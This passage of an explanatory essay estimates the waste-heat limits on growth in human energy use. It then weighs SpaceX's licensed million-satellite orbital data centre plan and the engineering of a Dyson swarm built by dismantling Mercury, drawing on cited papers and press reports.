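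*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) updated von Hoerner's work using limits on the heat stress that mammals can survive. Warming of about 7 K would make the tropics unlivable, and about 12 K would make most of the planet unlivable. Without feedbacks, human power use of 2.2 × 10^16 watts would cause 12 K of warming.

| Estimate | Warming allowed | Power needed (watts) | Doublings from 19 TW |
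|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner | 1 K | 2.1 × 10^15 | 6.8 |
| Chaisson | 3 K | 5 × 10^15 | 8.1 |
| Balbi and Lingam, harm to the biosphere | 6 K | 1.0 × 10^16 | 9.1 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 12 K | 2.2 × 10^16 | 10.2 |
| Balbi and Lingam, loss of water | 42 K | 9 × 10^16 | 12.2 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | up to boiling point | 4.3 × 10^17 | 14.5 |

The power figures for Chaisson and for Balbi and Lingam come from the balance above. The dates in this literature range from decades to a millennium, mostly because the assumed growth rates range from 1 to 15 per cent. The limits themselves are much closer together, since raising the permitted warming from 1 K to 42 K allows fewer than six more doublings of power use.

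The last row comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which calculates when waste heat would bring the Earth to 373 K, the boiling point of water. The paper gives 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth and 67 years at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres. The 67-year figure applies that rate to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and at 15 per cent a year they would need some 40 years to match today's total energy use. The paper also starts the Earth at 255 K, its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 288 K brings boiling forward by one doubling of energy use.

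The powers in the table all leave out feedbacks. With the IPCC's sensitivity of 0.8, Chaisson's 3 °C would take only about 100 times today's power, so his limit would arrive between one and two doublings earlier. There is also some evidence that a simple global average understates warming on land. Arnold describes a study by the climate scientist Mark Flanner, who added waste heat to a full climate model and let non-renewable energy use grow by 2 per cent a year. By 2100 the waste heat warmed whole continental regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C, while Arnold's simple balance gives less than 0.1 °C for the planet as a whole.

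### New heat and borrowed sunlight

The calculations so far assume that all the energy people use adds heat to the climate. This is true of fission and fusion, and of fossil fuels, which release in decades the energy of sunlight that plants stored over millions of years. Power that satellites collect in space and beam down also adds heat, because that light would otherwise have missed the Earth. Its advantage over a power station on the ground is that much of the heat lost in conversion is released in orbit.

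Solar panels on the ground are different because they intercept light that the Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway, and their electricity turns to heat elsewhere. Wind and hydroelectric power also run on sunlight the planet has already absorbed. Chaisson made the same distinction, according to a reader's comment on *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post about his article.

Solar panels still add some heat if they are darker than the surface they cover. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that perfectly black collectors over 40 per cent of the planet would absorb 6.9 × 10^16 watts and warm it by 12 K. That is three times the power that fusion or fossil fuel could supply for the same warming. But Mullan and Haqq-Misra count all the absorbed light as power used. If the panels turned a fifth of it into electricity, they would supply only 1.4 × 10^16 watts for the same 12 K of warming. Collectors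 that reflected as much light as the surface beneath them would add no heat. Covering the whole Earth with them would collect 1.2 × 10^17 watts but leave no room for anything else.

A more realistic ceiling for solar power is much lower. In 1973 the German physicist Robert Döpel, whose work Arnold revisits, assumed that panels with 20 per cent efficiency covered a tenth of the world's land. With half the incoming sunlight reaching the ground, they would produce about 520 terawatts, 27 times what humanity uses now, or a little under five doublings.

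### Can engineering get round the limit?

Higher efficiency lets people get more out of each joule, but the joule still becomes heat. Eliminating every conversion loss would allow about one and a half more doublings of useful energy without raising the limit in watts. Efficiency would solve the problem only if it helped stop growth in total energy use. Mullan and Haqq-Misra include a curve in which energy use levels off at 63 terawatts, and waste heat never matters much in that case.

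Reflecting sunlight would allow considerably more power use on Earth. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, or mirrors in orbit could shade the planet. To cancel the waste heat from a thousand times today's power, they would have to keep out about 16 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that running such a scheme would itself take power. Blocking all the sunlight would leave the planet dark and offset 1.2 × 10^17 watts of waste heat, a level that power use would reach after 12.6 doublings. After one more doubling, waste heat would overheat the planet even with all sunlight blocked.

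The oceans could store waste heat, but not for long. At a thousand times today's power use, it would warm all their water by 1 K about every nine years if none escaped. Döpel dismissed the idea in 1973.

The remaining option is to radiate the heat from orbit, but lifting hot water there takes nearly a hundred times as much energy as the heat it carries. A kilogram of water heated by 80 degrees carries about 0.33 million joules, and putting it into low orbit takes at least 30 million. Pipes running up a tower to radiators above the atmosphere would avoid most of this energy use, since the falling water could help lift the rising water. But a surface at 27 °C radiates only about 460 watts per square metre, so at a thousand times today's power the radiators would have to cover 8 per cent of the Earth's area.

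Using the power in space would be far easier than bringing it down to Earth, and Balbi and Lingam consider moving activity off the planet. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on finding other civilisations by their waste heat, similarly argues that overheating limits growth on a planet's surface but does not show that growth must end.

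Human power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. About seven of those doublings could happen on Earth before waste heat alone warmed the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would. Ten would bring the planet close to the limit of what people can survive, even in the calculation that leaves out feedbacks. No combination of shading and tolerated heat could allow more than about thirteen. A more plausible ceiling is seven to ten, so the other 34 to 37 would have to happen off Earth.

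## How much of the gap would today's space power plans close?

SpaceX has permission to launch a million solar-powered satellites, which together would raise human power use by about half a per cent. The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio frequencies, approved the plan on 25 November 2026. The satellites would carry computers for AI. Press reports put the total power of the system, called Starmind, at about 100 gigawatts (10^11 watts), which is one part in 3.8 quadrillion of the Sun's output.

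### What the FCC approved

The licence is narrower than headlines about it suggest. According to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026), it covers radio links for emergencies and for backup control of the satellites, which would normally communicate by laser. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's description of the decision, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part". SpaceX proposed orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, but the approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometres.

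According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite in service by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The licence lasts 15 years from when the first satellite enters service.

The FCC put off deciding on SpaceX's plan to move old satellites from orbits above 600 kilometres into higher "graveyard" orbits, or into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. It found that SpaceX had given too little detail, so the company must apply again before it launches satellites that depend on the plan. The FCC also treated effects on the environment and on astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, and it did not assess whether the computers would pay for themselves or stay cool.

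To meet the deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch 500,000 satellites in the final two years, or about 680 a day. Its Starlink internet network, the largest in orbit, has slightly more than 11,000, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). SpaceX has been launching those in bulk since 2019, and at the same average pace a million would take more than six centuries. Amazon's satellite unit and other objectors told the FCC that the project could take centuries, which is fair if launches do not speed up. SpaceX is relying on Starship, a much larger reusable rocket that it is still developing. Musk has guessed that the first Starmind computers could launch in the third quarter of 2027.

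Other companies have similar plans. SpacePolicyOnline cites a list of nine compiled by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation. Google launched a test satellite for its version, Project Suncatcher, in October 2026.

### From satellites to watts

The reported licence terms do not include a figure for power. Press reports suggest that each satellite would have solar arrays of about 150 kilowatts. A million such arrays would supply 150 gigawatts, more than the total of 100 gigawatts, possibly because the computers would get only part of the output.

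The size of the satellites provides a rough check. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports it as 70 to 75 metres. Panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would need about 550 square metres to produce 150 kilowatts. A strip 70 metres long and 8 metres wide would provide that area, which seems plausible. If every satellite were a solid square of solar panels 75 metres on a side, the million would produce 1.5 terawatts, or 8 per cent of human power use, and the true figure can hardly be higher.

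At 100 gigawatts, Starmind would use about twice as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2024, but it would be small compared with the whole energy system. At 1.7 per cent growth a year, humanity's power use rises by that much in under four months. Starmind would raise humanity's score on the Kardashev scale by about 0.0002.

SpaceX nevertheless described the plan as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk's 1m satellite plan* (2026) reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, repeated the phrase in February but attributed it to SpaceX. By November, according to Imperatrice's *Civilisation de Kardachev de type II* (2026), the FCC itself was saying that the project promises to bring humanity closer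 to Type II.

Taken literally, that is true of any new power station. Starmind would provide less than a hundredth of one of the 44 doublings needed to match the Sun's output. The claim is more interesting if it means that the same method, on a larger scale, could close much of the gap to Type II. That would depend on the cost of satellites, the room in orbit and the mass that rockets can lift.

### Why computers, and at what cost

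Computing suits space because a data centre needs to send back only its results, which weigh nothing. A factory in orbit would have to send its goods down, and a power station would have to beam its electricity through the atmosphere to a receiver.

Some orbits follow the line between day and night, so a satellite in one almost never enters the Earth's shadow. Its solar panels receive 1,361 watts per square metre nearly all the time, roughly five times the average in a sunny desert.

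The FCC has approved a demonstration mirror from the company Reflect Orbital that would test whether a satellite can redirect sunlight onto chosen places on Earth, according to TechSpot's *FCC approves giant mirror satellite designed to beam sunlight to Earth* (2026). Because the Sun appears about half a degree wide, a flat mirror 600 kilometres up would spread its light over a patch at least 5.6 kilometres across. A mirror of 1,000 square metres would give that patch less than a ten-thousandth of full daylight. Matching the midday Sun over one patch would take roughly 20,000 such mirrors.

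Cooling is a less obvious advantage of orbit than company statements suggest. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) lists "radiative cooling" among the attractions of orbit. A data centre in space needs no water, but it can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at 60 °C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers would need a radiator of at least 72 square metres, which is much smaller than its solar array. Cooling therefore adds weight and plumbing but does not rule out such a satellite.

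Launch costs are harder to dismiss. Suppose a complete satellite, with its panels, radiators and chips, lasts five years and supplies 100 watts per kilogram, which is optimistic. Each kilowatt then takes 10 kilograms. On the ground, a kilowatt for five years comes to 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $3,500 at 8 cents each. Launch alone would therefore cost more than the electricity it replaces unless the price fell from today's few thousand dollars a kilogram to below about $350. At 50 watts per kilogram, the break-even price would be $175.

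Even if launches were free, running AI servers in orbit would save only a modest share of their total cost. The servers cost roughly $30,000 for each kilowatt they draw, many times what five years of electricity costs. If a satellite lost a ninth of its computing work to radiation and to faults that no technician could reach, the loss would cancel the saving on electricity. Chips in orbit would therefore have to be nearly as reliable as chips on the ground to save money.

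The better argument for putting data centres in orbit is that companies may be unable to get enough power on the ground quickly enough. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX cited limits on power, land and cooling for data centres on Earth in its application. A company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection might be willing to pay more to launch. But this argument depends on permits and power lines remaining slow, and companies also have to wait for rockets and satellites.

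SpaceX asked the FCC to waive some of its usual procedure, arguing that its launch record made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". But it has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk for investors, so the warning does not show that SpaceX expects to fail. It is still a reason not to treat the million satellites as a forecast.

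### How much room there is near the Earth

A million satellites would already crowd the best orbits. A ring around the Earth 750 kilometres up is about 45,000 kilometres long, and a million 70-metre satellites laid end to end would stretch 70,000 kilometres, so SpaceX would have to spread them over many rings at different heights and angles. Rings that follow the day–night line at slightly different angles cross near the poles, where satellites could collide. The FCC accepted SpaceX's commitments on debris, but astrophysicist Adam Becker has warned of a chain reaction of collisions that could damage other systems in low orbit.

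If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace and dispose of 200,000 a year. If these weighed one tonne each and burned up on re-entry, they would add 200,000 tonnes of material a year to the upper atmosphere, about ten times as much as meteoroids do. This may be why SpaceX wants to move old satellites to graveyard orbits, though those orbits would fill up too.

Even if engineers solved all of this and filled the whole sunlit ring between 500 and 1,002 kilometres in altitude with panels, the ring would catch 3.1 × 10^16 watts of sunlight, less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output. They could not really fill it, because lower satellites circle the Earth faster than higher ones. The table compares the ring's power with other levels of power, assuming that panels convert a fifth of the light.

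| | Electric power (watts) | Multiple of human use | Share of the Sun's output | Doublings from 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind, as reported | 1.0 × 10^11 | 0.005 | 2.6 × 10^-16 | 0 |
| A million solid squares of panels, 75 m wide | 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.08 | 4 × 10^-15 | 4 |
| Sunlit ring, 500–1,002 km, completely filled | 6.1 × 10^15 | 320 | 1.6 × 10^-11 | 16 |
| Disc out to geostationary height (35,800 km), completely filled | 1.5 × 10^18 | 80,000 | 4 × 10^-9 | 24 |
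| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | 20 million | 10^-6 | 32 |

Low orbit does not escape the waste-heat limit either. From 750 kilometres up, the Earth fills more than a quarter of the sky, so about a quarter of the heat from a satellite's radiators would reach the planet, and the atmosphere and ground would absorb nearly all of it. Power use in low orbit could therefore be about four times as large as on the ground for the same warming, which allows two extra doublings. Collectors much farther away would avoid the problem, since little of their heat would reach the Earth.

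### A millionth of the Sun

In June 2026 Musk spoke of using a millionth of the Sun's power for AI. That is 3.8 × 10^20 watts, about twenty million times humanity's total power use and 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Starmind's power would have to double almost 32 times to match it. If Starmind were complete in 2040 and space power then doubled every year, it would reach that level around 2072. At 1.7 per cent a year, the growth rate of today's energy supply, it would take about 1,300 years.

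Even if the collectors used all the light that reached them, they would need to face the Sun over an area equal to a disc with a radius of 299,000 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. If they converted a fifth of the light, the disc would reach well beyond the Moon's orbit. Orbits around the Sun have enough room for this, and collectors there would not have to share space with the Earth and its satellites.

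Getting the material there from the Earth is the larger difficulty. If satellites wear out and operators replace them, the power they supply settles at:

power in orbit = mass launched each year × satellite lifetime × power per kilogram

If the hardware produces 100 watts per kilogram and lasts five years, maintaining Starmind's 100 gigawatts would require launching 200,000 tonnes a year. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would have to fly 2,000 times a year, or five or six times a day. Matching all the power humanity uses now would take 38 million tonnes a year and more than a thousand flights a day, about a hundredth as many as airlines run.

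Launch energy would not be the obstacle at that level. A rocket the size of Starship burns about a thousand tonnes of methane, which releases some 5 × 10^13 joules, or 500 million joules for each kilogram of a 100-tonne cargo. A satellite that supplies 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much energy in about two months. Replacing satellites fast enough to keep supplying 19 terawatts would use about 19 exajoules of fuel a year, 3 per cent of world energy supply.

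The same approach would not work for collecting a millionth of the Sun's output. At 100 watts per kilogram, the satellites would have a mass of 3.8 × 10^18 kilograms, as much as the top nine or ten metres of rock across all the land on Earth. Launching them over a thousand years, with no replacements, would burn fuel at an average rate of 6 × 10^16 watts. Nearly all of that would become heat in the air or on the ground. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that about a third of that power would make most of the planet unlivable.

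Lighter satellites would help, because a bare sheet of solar cells or mirrors can supply far more power per kilogram than a satellite full of computers. Every tenfold gain in power per kilogram allows a little over three more doublings of power for the same launch mass. But the computers and radiators still have to go somewhere. The heat from launches is a problem only for material that starts on the Earth. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, compared with 2.8 million from the Moon. The Moon also has no air, so an electric track could launch material into space without burning any fuel.

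## What would it take to build a collector around the Sun?

A collector that caught most of the Sun's light would need far more material than rockets could lift from the Earth. The best-known plan is to take the planet Mercury apart for material, which would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 78 minutes, or three billion years of human energy supply at the 2025 rate.

### Dyson's proposal

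Dyson suggested in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) that astronomers look for civilisations that had already surrounded their stars. He argued that matter and energy limit how far a technical species can expand. In the solar system, he took these limits to be the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the output of the Sun.

Dyson supported this with a few calculations. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply population and industry by about a trillion in 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10^37 joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, Jupiter's mass would form a layer of about two tonnes per square metre, two or three metres thick. Dyson thought people could live comfortably in such a layer, and that it could hold all the machinery needed to use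 the sunlight falling on it.

Dyson was describing a place to live, and a collector that only supplied power could be hundreds of times lighter. He argued that a civilisation that built such a habitat would have to get rid of its waste heat, so its star would look like a dark object at 200 to 300 K, shining in infrared light. He did not predict that humanity would build one.

### Why a swarm and not a shell

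Dyson had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *White Dwarfs and Dyson Spheres*, 2015) on independent orbits. But he also wrote of a "spherical shell revolving around the sun", and many readers pictured a solid one. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such objects in infrared data, notes that critics have attacked the proposal on this mistaken assumption from the start.

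A solid shell would be too weak to hold itself up. The Sun's gravity would pull every part inwards, and each part would be supported only by its neighbours, as in a dome. Spinning the shell would reduce the load at the equator but not at the poles. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, estimates that a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need a material with about seven times the strength per kilogram of graphene, one of the strongest materials known. Even that would not be enough, because a thin shell under compression buckles long before the material fails. McInnes speculates that sensors and actuators throughout the shell could stop it from buckling, and that the pressure of sunlight could carry part of the load.

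A shell would also drift. Inside a uniform hollow sphere, the gravitational pulls from all sides cancel, so the shell and the Sun would exert no net force on each other. After any small push, the shell would keep moving until it hit the Sun. This seems the easier problem to manage, since a shell moving at one metre per second would take more than 4,000 years to reach the Sun.

McInnes found one case in which a shell would stay in place without steering. The shell must surround the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other, and that body must have less than a ninth of their combined mass. In the Sun-Jupiter pair, a shell around Jupiter would meet both conditions, but a shell around the Sun would still be unstable.

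The collectors in a swarm have none of these problems. Each one falls freely around the Sun as a planet does, so it needs no support and can be as thin as its builders can make it. But millions or billions of collectors have to avoid each other.

### The energy to take a planet apart

The gravitational binding energy of a body is the least energy that would pull it apart and move all the pieces far away from each other. For a sphere of uniform density it is

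U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. Mercury's binding energy is about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Because mass enters as a square, larger planets are much harder to take apart.

| Body | Binding energy (joules) | Per kilogram | Time for the Sun to radiate it | Years of human supply at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.08 million | 0.2 seconds | 125,000 |
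| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.4 million | 78 minutes | 3 billion |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | 38 million | about a week | 370 billion |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 | 1,100 million | 170 years | 3.4 quadrillion |

The uniform-density formula gives slightly low values for the Earth and Jupiter, which are denser towards the centre. Dyson's figure for Jupiter is about five times the one in the table, which allows for inefficiency and for moving the material to new orbits.

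Taking Jupiter apart would require over a million times as much energy as taking Mercury apart, although Jupiter has fewer than 6,000 times the mass. Mercury is also rich in metal and close to the Sun, where each square metre of collector receives nearly seven times as much light as it would near the Earth. Dismantling Mercury would still take three billion years of human energy supply, so people could not do the work with energy from Earth. The collectors would have to provide most of it.

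### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a preprint mainly about sending probes to other galaxies, describes a way to build collectors around the Sun. Machines on Mercury would launch material, factories in space would turn it into collectors, and the collectors would beam power back to Mercury to launch more material.

Their finished swarm would orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into the reflecting surfaces, they would weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample and think the likeliest structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by a network of struts. They made five assumptions about the work:

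- The collectors convert and deliver a third of the sunlight they catch.
- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power lifts material, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and place them in orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

The first array would be small for the project but large by present standards. People had put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit by 2023, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023).

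One round of the feedback works as follows. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, so:

1 square kilometre × 9,100 watts per square metre × 1/3 = 3.0 gigawatts delivered

3.0 gigawatts × 1/10 = 300 megawatts for lifting

300 megawatts ÷ 9 million joules per kilogram = 34 kilograms launched per second

34 × 1/2 ÷ 3.92 = 4.3 square metres of new collector per second

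Launching a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes 9 million joules. At this rate, one square kilometre of collectors would power the launch of enough material for another 135 square kilometres every year, or about 675 in five years. Six rounds of 675-fold growth, taking 30 years in total, would be more than enough to turn one square kilometre into a complete sphere.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, the last of Mercury leaves after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass goes in the final four years. Recalculating from the five assumptions gives about 35 years. In either case, the final batch would need another five years to become working collectors.

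### What sets the pace

In this model, a collector takes less than three days to generate as much energy as it took to launch its material, but five years to make and place. This processing delay therefore matters more than anything else in the model. The table shows how long the recalculated version takes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Years until all of Mercury has left |
|---|---|
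| None | 35 |
| Collectors half as efficient | 40 |
| First array of one square metre instead of one square kilometre | 49 |
| A hundredth of the power lifts material instead of a tenth | 58 |
| Processing takes ten years instead of five | 62 |
| Processing takes one year instead of five | 10 |

Starting with an array a million times smaller adds only 14 years, because growth makes up the difference in a few rounds. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly conclude that the details matter little as long as the feedback works.

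The model calculates how fast the energy supply could grow but assumes there are always enough diggers, refineries and launchers to use it. Whether the feedback would work depends on those machines. In the recalculated version, the number of collectors doubles about every eight and a half months, close to the fastest of Binder's cases for an automated economy on Earth, and the machinery would have to keep up. In the last year it would launch about three-quarters of the planet, lowering the ground by an average of seven centimetres a second. Each second, the launchers would send up more material than all the world's mines, quarries and wells now produce in half a century.

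Only self-replicating machinery could grow on that scale, since no workforce could build the equipment by hand. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually automate any task they can perform, including building new factories, and that whatever exists in nature can be copied. Their main evidence is that living things already replicate themselves. They describe a one-gram acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. They also cite two designs from 1980, NASA's self-replicating lunar factory and Robert Freitas's self-replicating space probe.

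These examples are evidence that machines can copy themselves, but not that they could do so in months. Freitas's replicator weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathered its fusion fuel slowly. At that rate, the 55 doublings between one square kilometre and a complete sphere would take about 27,000 years. An acorn grows from air, water and soil at mild temperatures, whereas a factory on Mercury would have to refine metal from dry rock in a vacuum. Sandberg has since said that his main worry is planning how many machines of each kind to build, and when, rather than energy or heat.

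The journal version of the paper cuts the preprint's eight-page section on launching the probes to one paragraph, which leaves out the Mercury calculation. The 31-year figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how fast the feedback could run.

### The heat problem

A more specific objection is that the machines on Mercury would melt, because waste heat could leave the planet only as radiation, as on Earth. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the preprint, applies the Stefan–Boltzmann law to Mercury's 7.5 × 10^13 square metres of surface. If the Sun's whole output went into the planet as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 K.

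In the model, Mercury never receives that much power, because the collectors always lag five years behind the launches. When the last material leaves, only about 0.4 per cent of the sphere is in place, delivering about 5 × 10^23 watts, a little over a thousandth of the Sun's output. Even so, if nine-tenths of that power became heat on the ground, Mercury's surface would reach about 18,000 K, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

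The second law of thermodynamics allows so much power to be concentrated on a small planet, although some critics have said it does not. It does rule out using mirrors alone, because they cannot heat a surface beyond the temperature of the Sun that lights them. Mirrors could put at most about 5 × 10^21 watts on Mercury, a hundredth of what the model requires. In the preprint's design, the collectors convert the sunlight into another form of energy before beaming it to Mercury, and they radiate the waste heat from that conversion into space. The second law allows this, just as it allows an electric welder to run on solar panels.

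Melting would still be a problem. Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at up to about 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant known material, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K. The table shows how long it would take to lift the whole planet if its surface had to stay at or below a given temperature. The blog post assumed that each joule spent on lifting leaves one joule of heat behind. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a tenth of the power does the lifting, which would leave nine joules of heat for each joule of lifting if all of the losses occurred on Mercury.

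| Highest surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | One joule of heat per joule of lifting | Nine joules of heat per joule of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 52 years | 470 years |

These times assume that Mercury keeps its present surface area. As the planet shrank, it would have less surface to radiate heat from, so the work would take about two-thirds longer. The generous case at 2,000 K would then take 1,400 years.

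The objection therefore rules out the 31-year schedule for dismantling the whole planet, but it affects the early stages much less. In the recalculated model, Mercury's surface would not reach 2,000 K until about year 26, when the machines would have launched less than a ten-thousandth of the planet. Collectors made from that material would supply about 10^22 watts, roughly 500 million times what humanity uses now. Going from current human power use to the Sun's output takes 44 doublings, and these collectors would achieve 29 of them.

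### Thinner collectors and smaller bodies

The most effective way to address this problem is to make the collectors lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg got their half-millimetre of iron by spreading out the available mass, but a collector could work with much less. An iron film one micrometre thick weighs about 8 grams per square metre. A full sphere of it at Mercury's distance would need 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, a thousandth of the planet's mass.

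According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, removing a small fraction of the planet takes about 5/3 of that fraction of its binding energy, because material near the surface is the hardest to lift. If half of the launched material were usable, the micrometre film would require lifting 0.2 per cent of Mercury. With the surface at 2,000 K, that would take about three years in the generous case and 25 years in the other.

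Besides film, a working swarm would need engines, radiators and transmitters to turn the light into useful power, and these would add mass. If they made the whole system ten times as heavy, the times would rise to about 28 and 250 years.

Asteroids are another source of material. They lie far apart, so they can radiate their heat more easily than one planet can, and their gravity is weak. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes about a seventieth of the energy it takes on Mercury. But sunlight in the asteroid belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so a collector there would take about as long as one at Mercury to generate the energy used to launch it.

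The asteroid belt has a mass of 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1 per cent of Mercury's. At Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, it would cover less than 1 per cent of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, but made into film a micrometre thick, it could cover the sphere more than three times over. Sandberg now prefers foils so thin that sunlight holds them up. He says that making them would take only the largest asteroids and would leave Mercury intact.

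The blog post describes several ways to keep mining Mercury itself. Machines could throw rock a few hundred metres up for heavy satellites to scoop up on low passes, so that most of the heat would go into the satellites. Rings around the planet could carry extra radiators. Storing the heat underground would work only at low power, because heat takes centuries to spread far into the rock. The post also notes that the builders could cover Mercury with panels before launching anything. The planet's sunlit face receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, nearly the same as the Earth's. In the recalculated model, the orbiting collectors take about 19 years to reach the point where they capture that much power.

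### What a finished swarm would supply

A swarm in steady use has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs, just as a planet does. Wright models it as a thin layer at a distance R from the star, with collectors facing inwards and radiators facing outwards. Its temperature is

T = T\* × √(R\* / R)

where T\* is the temperature of the star's surface, 5,772 K for the Sun, and R\* is the star's radius. A swarm at the Earth's distance would be at about 394 K, or 120 °C, and one at Mercury's distance at about 633 K.

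These temperatures limit how much useful work a collector can do. Light from a hot star carries little entropy for its energy, while infrared light from a warm radiator carries much more. An engine running between a star at temperature T\* and a radiator at temperature T can turn at most 1 − T/T\* of the sunlight into work, and must give up the rest as heat to carry the entropy away. Wright shows that this rule, the Carnot limit, holds for an ideal swarm. The limit also allows for optical circulators, which stop the collectors from radiating light back towards the star. An ordinary heat engine running at maximum power can convert at most 1 − √(T/T\*), which is less.

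| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Ceiling on useful work | Ordinary heat engine at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | 633 K | 89% | 67% |
| Earth's orbit | 394 K | 93% | 74% |
| 2.13 times the Earth's distance | 270 K | 95% | 78% |

Wright gives a limit of about 95 per cent at the Earth's distance from the Sun, using rounder temperatures. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one-third is far below all these limits. Even at that efficiency, a swarm that caught all the Sun's light would deliver 1.3 × 10^26 watts, almost seven trillion times what humanity uses today.

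A larger, cooler swarm would be only slightly more efficient. Wright calculates that halving the wasted share takes sixteen times the mass. A builder with little material would get more power by placing it as close to the star as the equipment can stand, because the stronger light more than makes up for the lower efficiency. The early collectors in a growing swarm would therefore be hot.

Collectors in random orbits would also shade each other. If their total area equalled that of the sphere, as in the Mercury plan, they would catch about 63 per cent of the light, and three times that area would catch 95 per cent. Wright finds that a large but limited mass is usually best used in an overlapping swarm that orbits closer to the star than a solid shell of the same area would.

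Several layers could use the same sunlight more than once, with each outer layer running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright calculates that five layers, from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could do useful work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. The outermost would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Extra layers would not help computers that use the least energy physics allows, because a single outer layer could do the same number of calculations.

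Solar cells impose a tighter limit, because they lose efficiency as they warm up. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a swarm of solar cells. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the cells would be at around 400 K and could convert at most 25 per cent of the light, according to pv magazine. Peters preferred a partial swarm at 2.13 times that distance, covering 22 per cent of the sphere. It would supply 1.56 × 10^25 watts of electricity, which is 4 per cent of the Sun's output and about 800 billion times human power use.

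That swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, or about half a kilogram per square metre of cells. Mercury could not supply that much. Armstrong and Sandberg put the planet at about 30 per cent silicate, and even if that were all quartz, it would contain only about a third of the silicon needed. Peters concludes that the solar system as a whole has enough.

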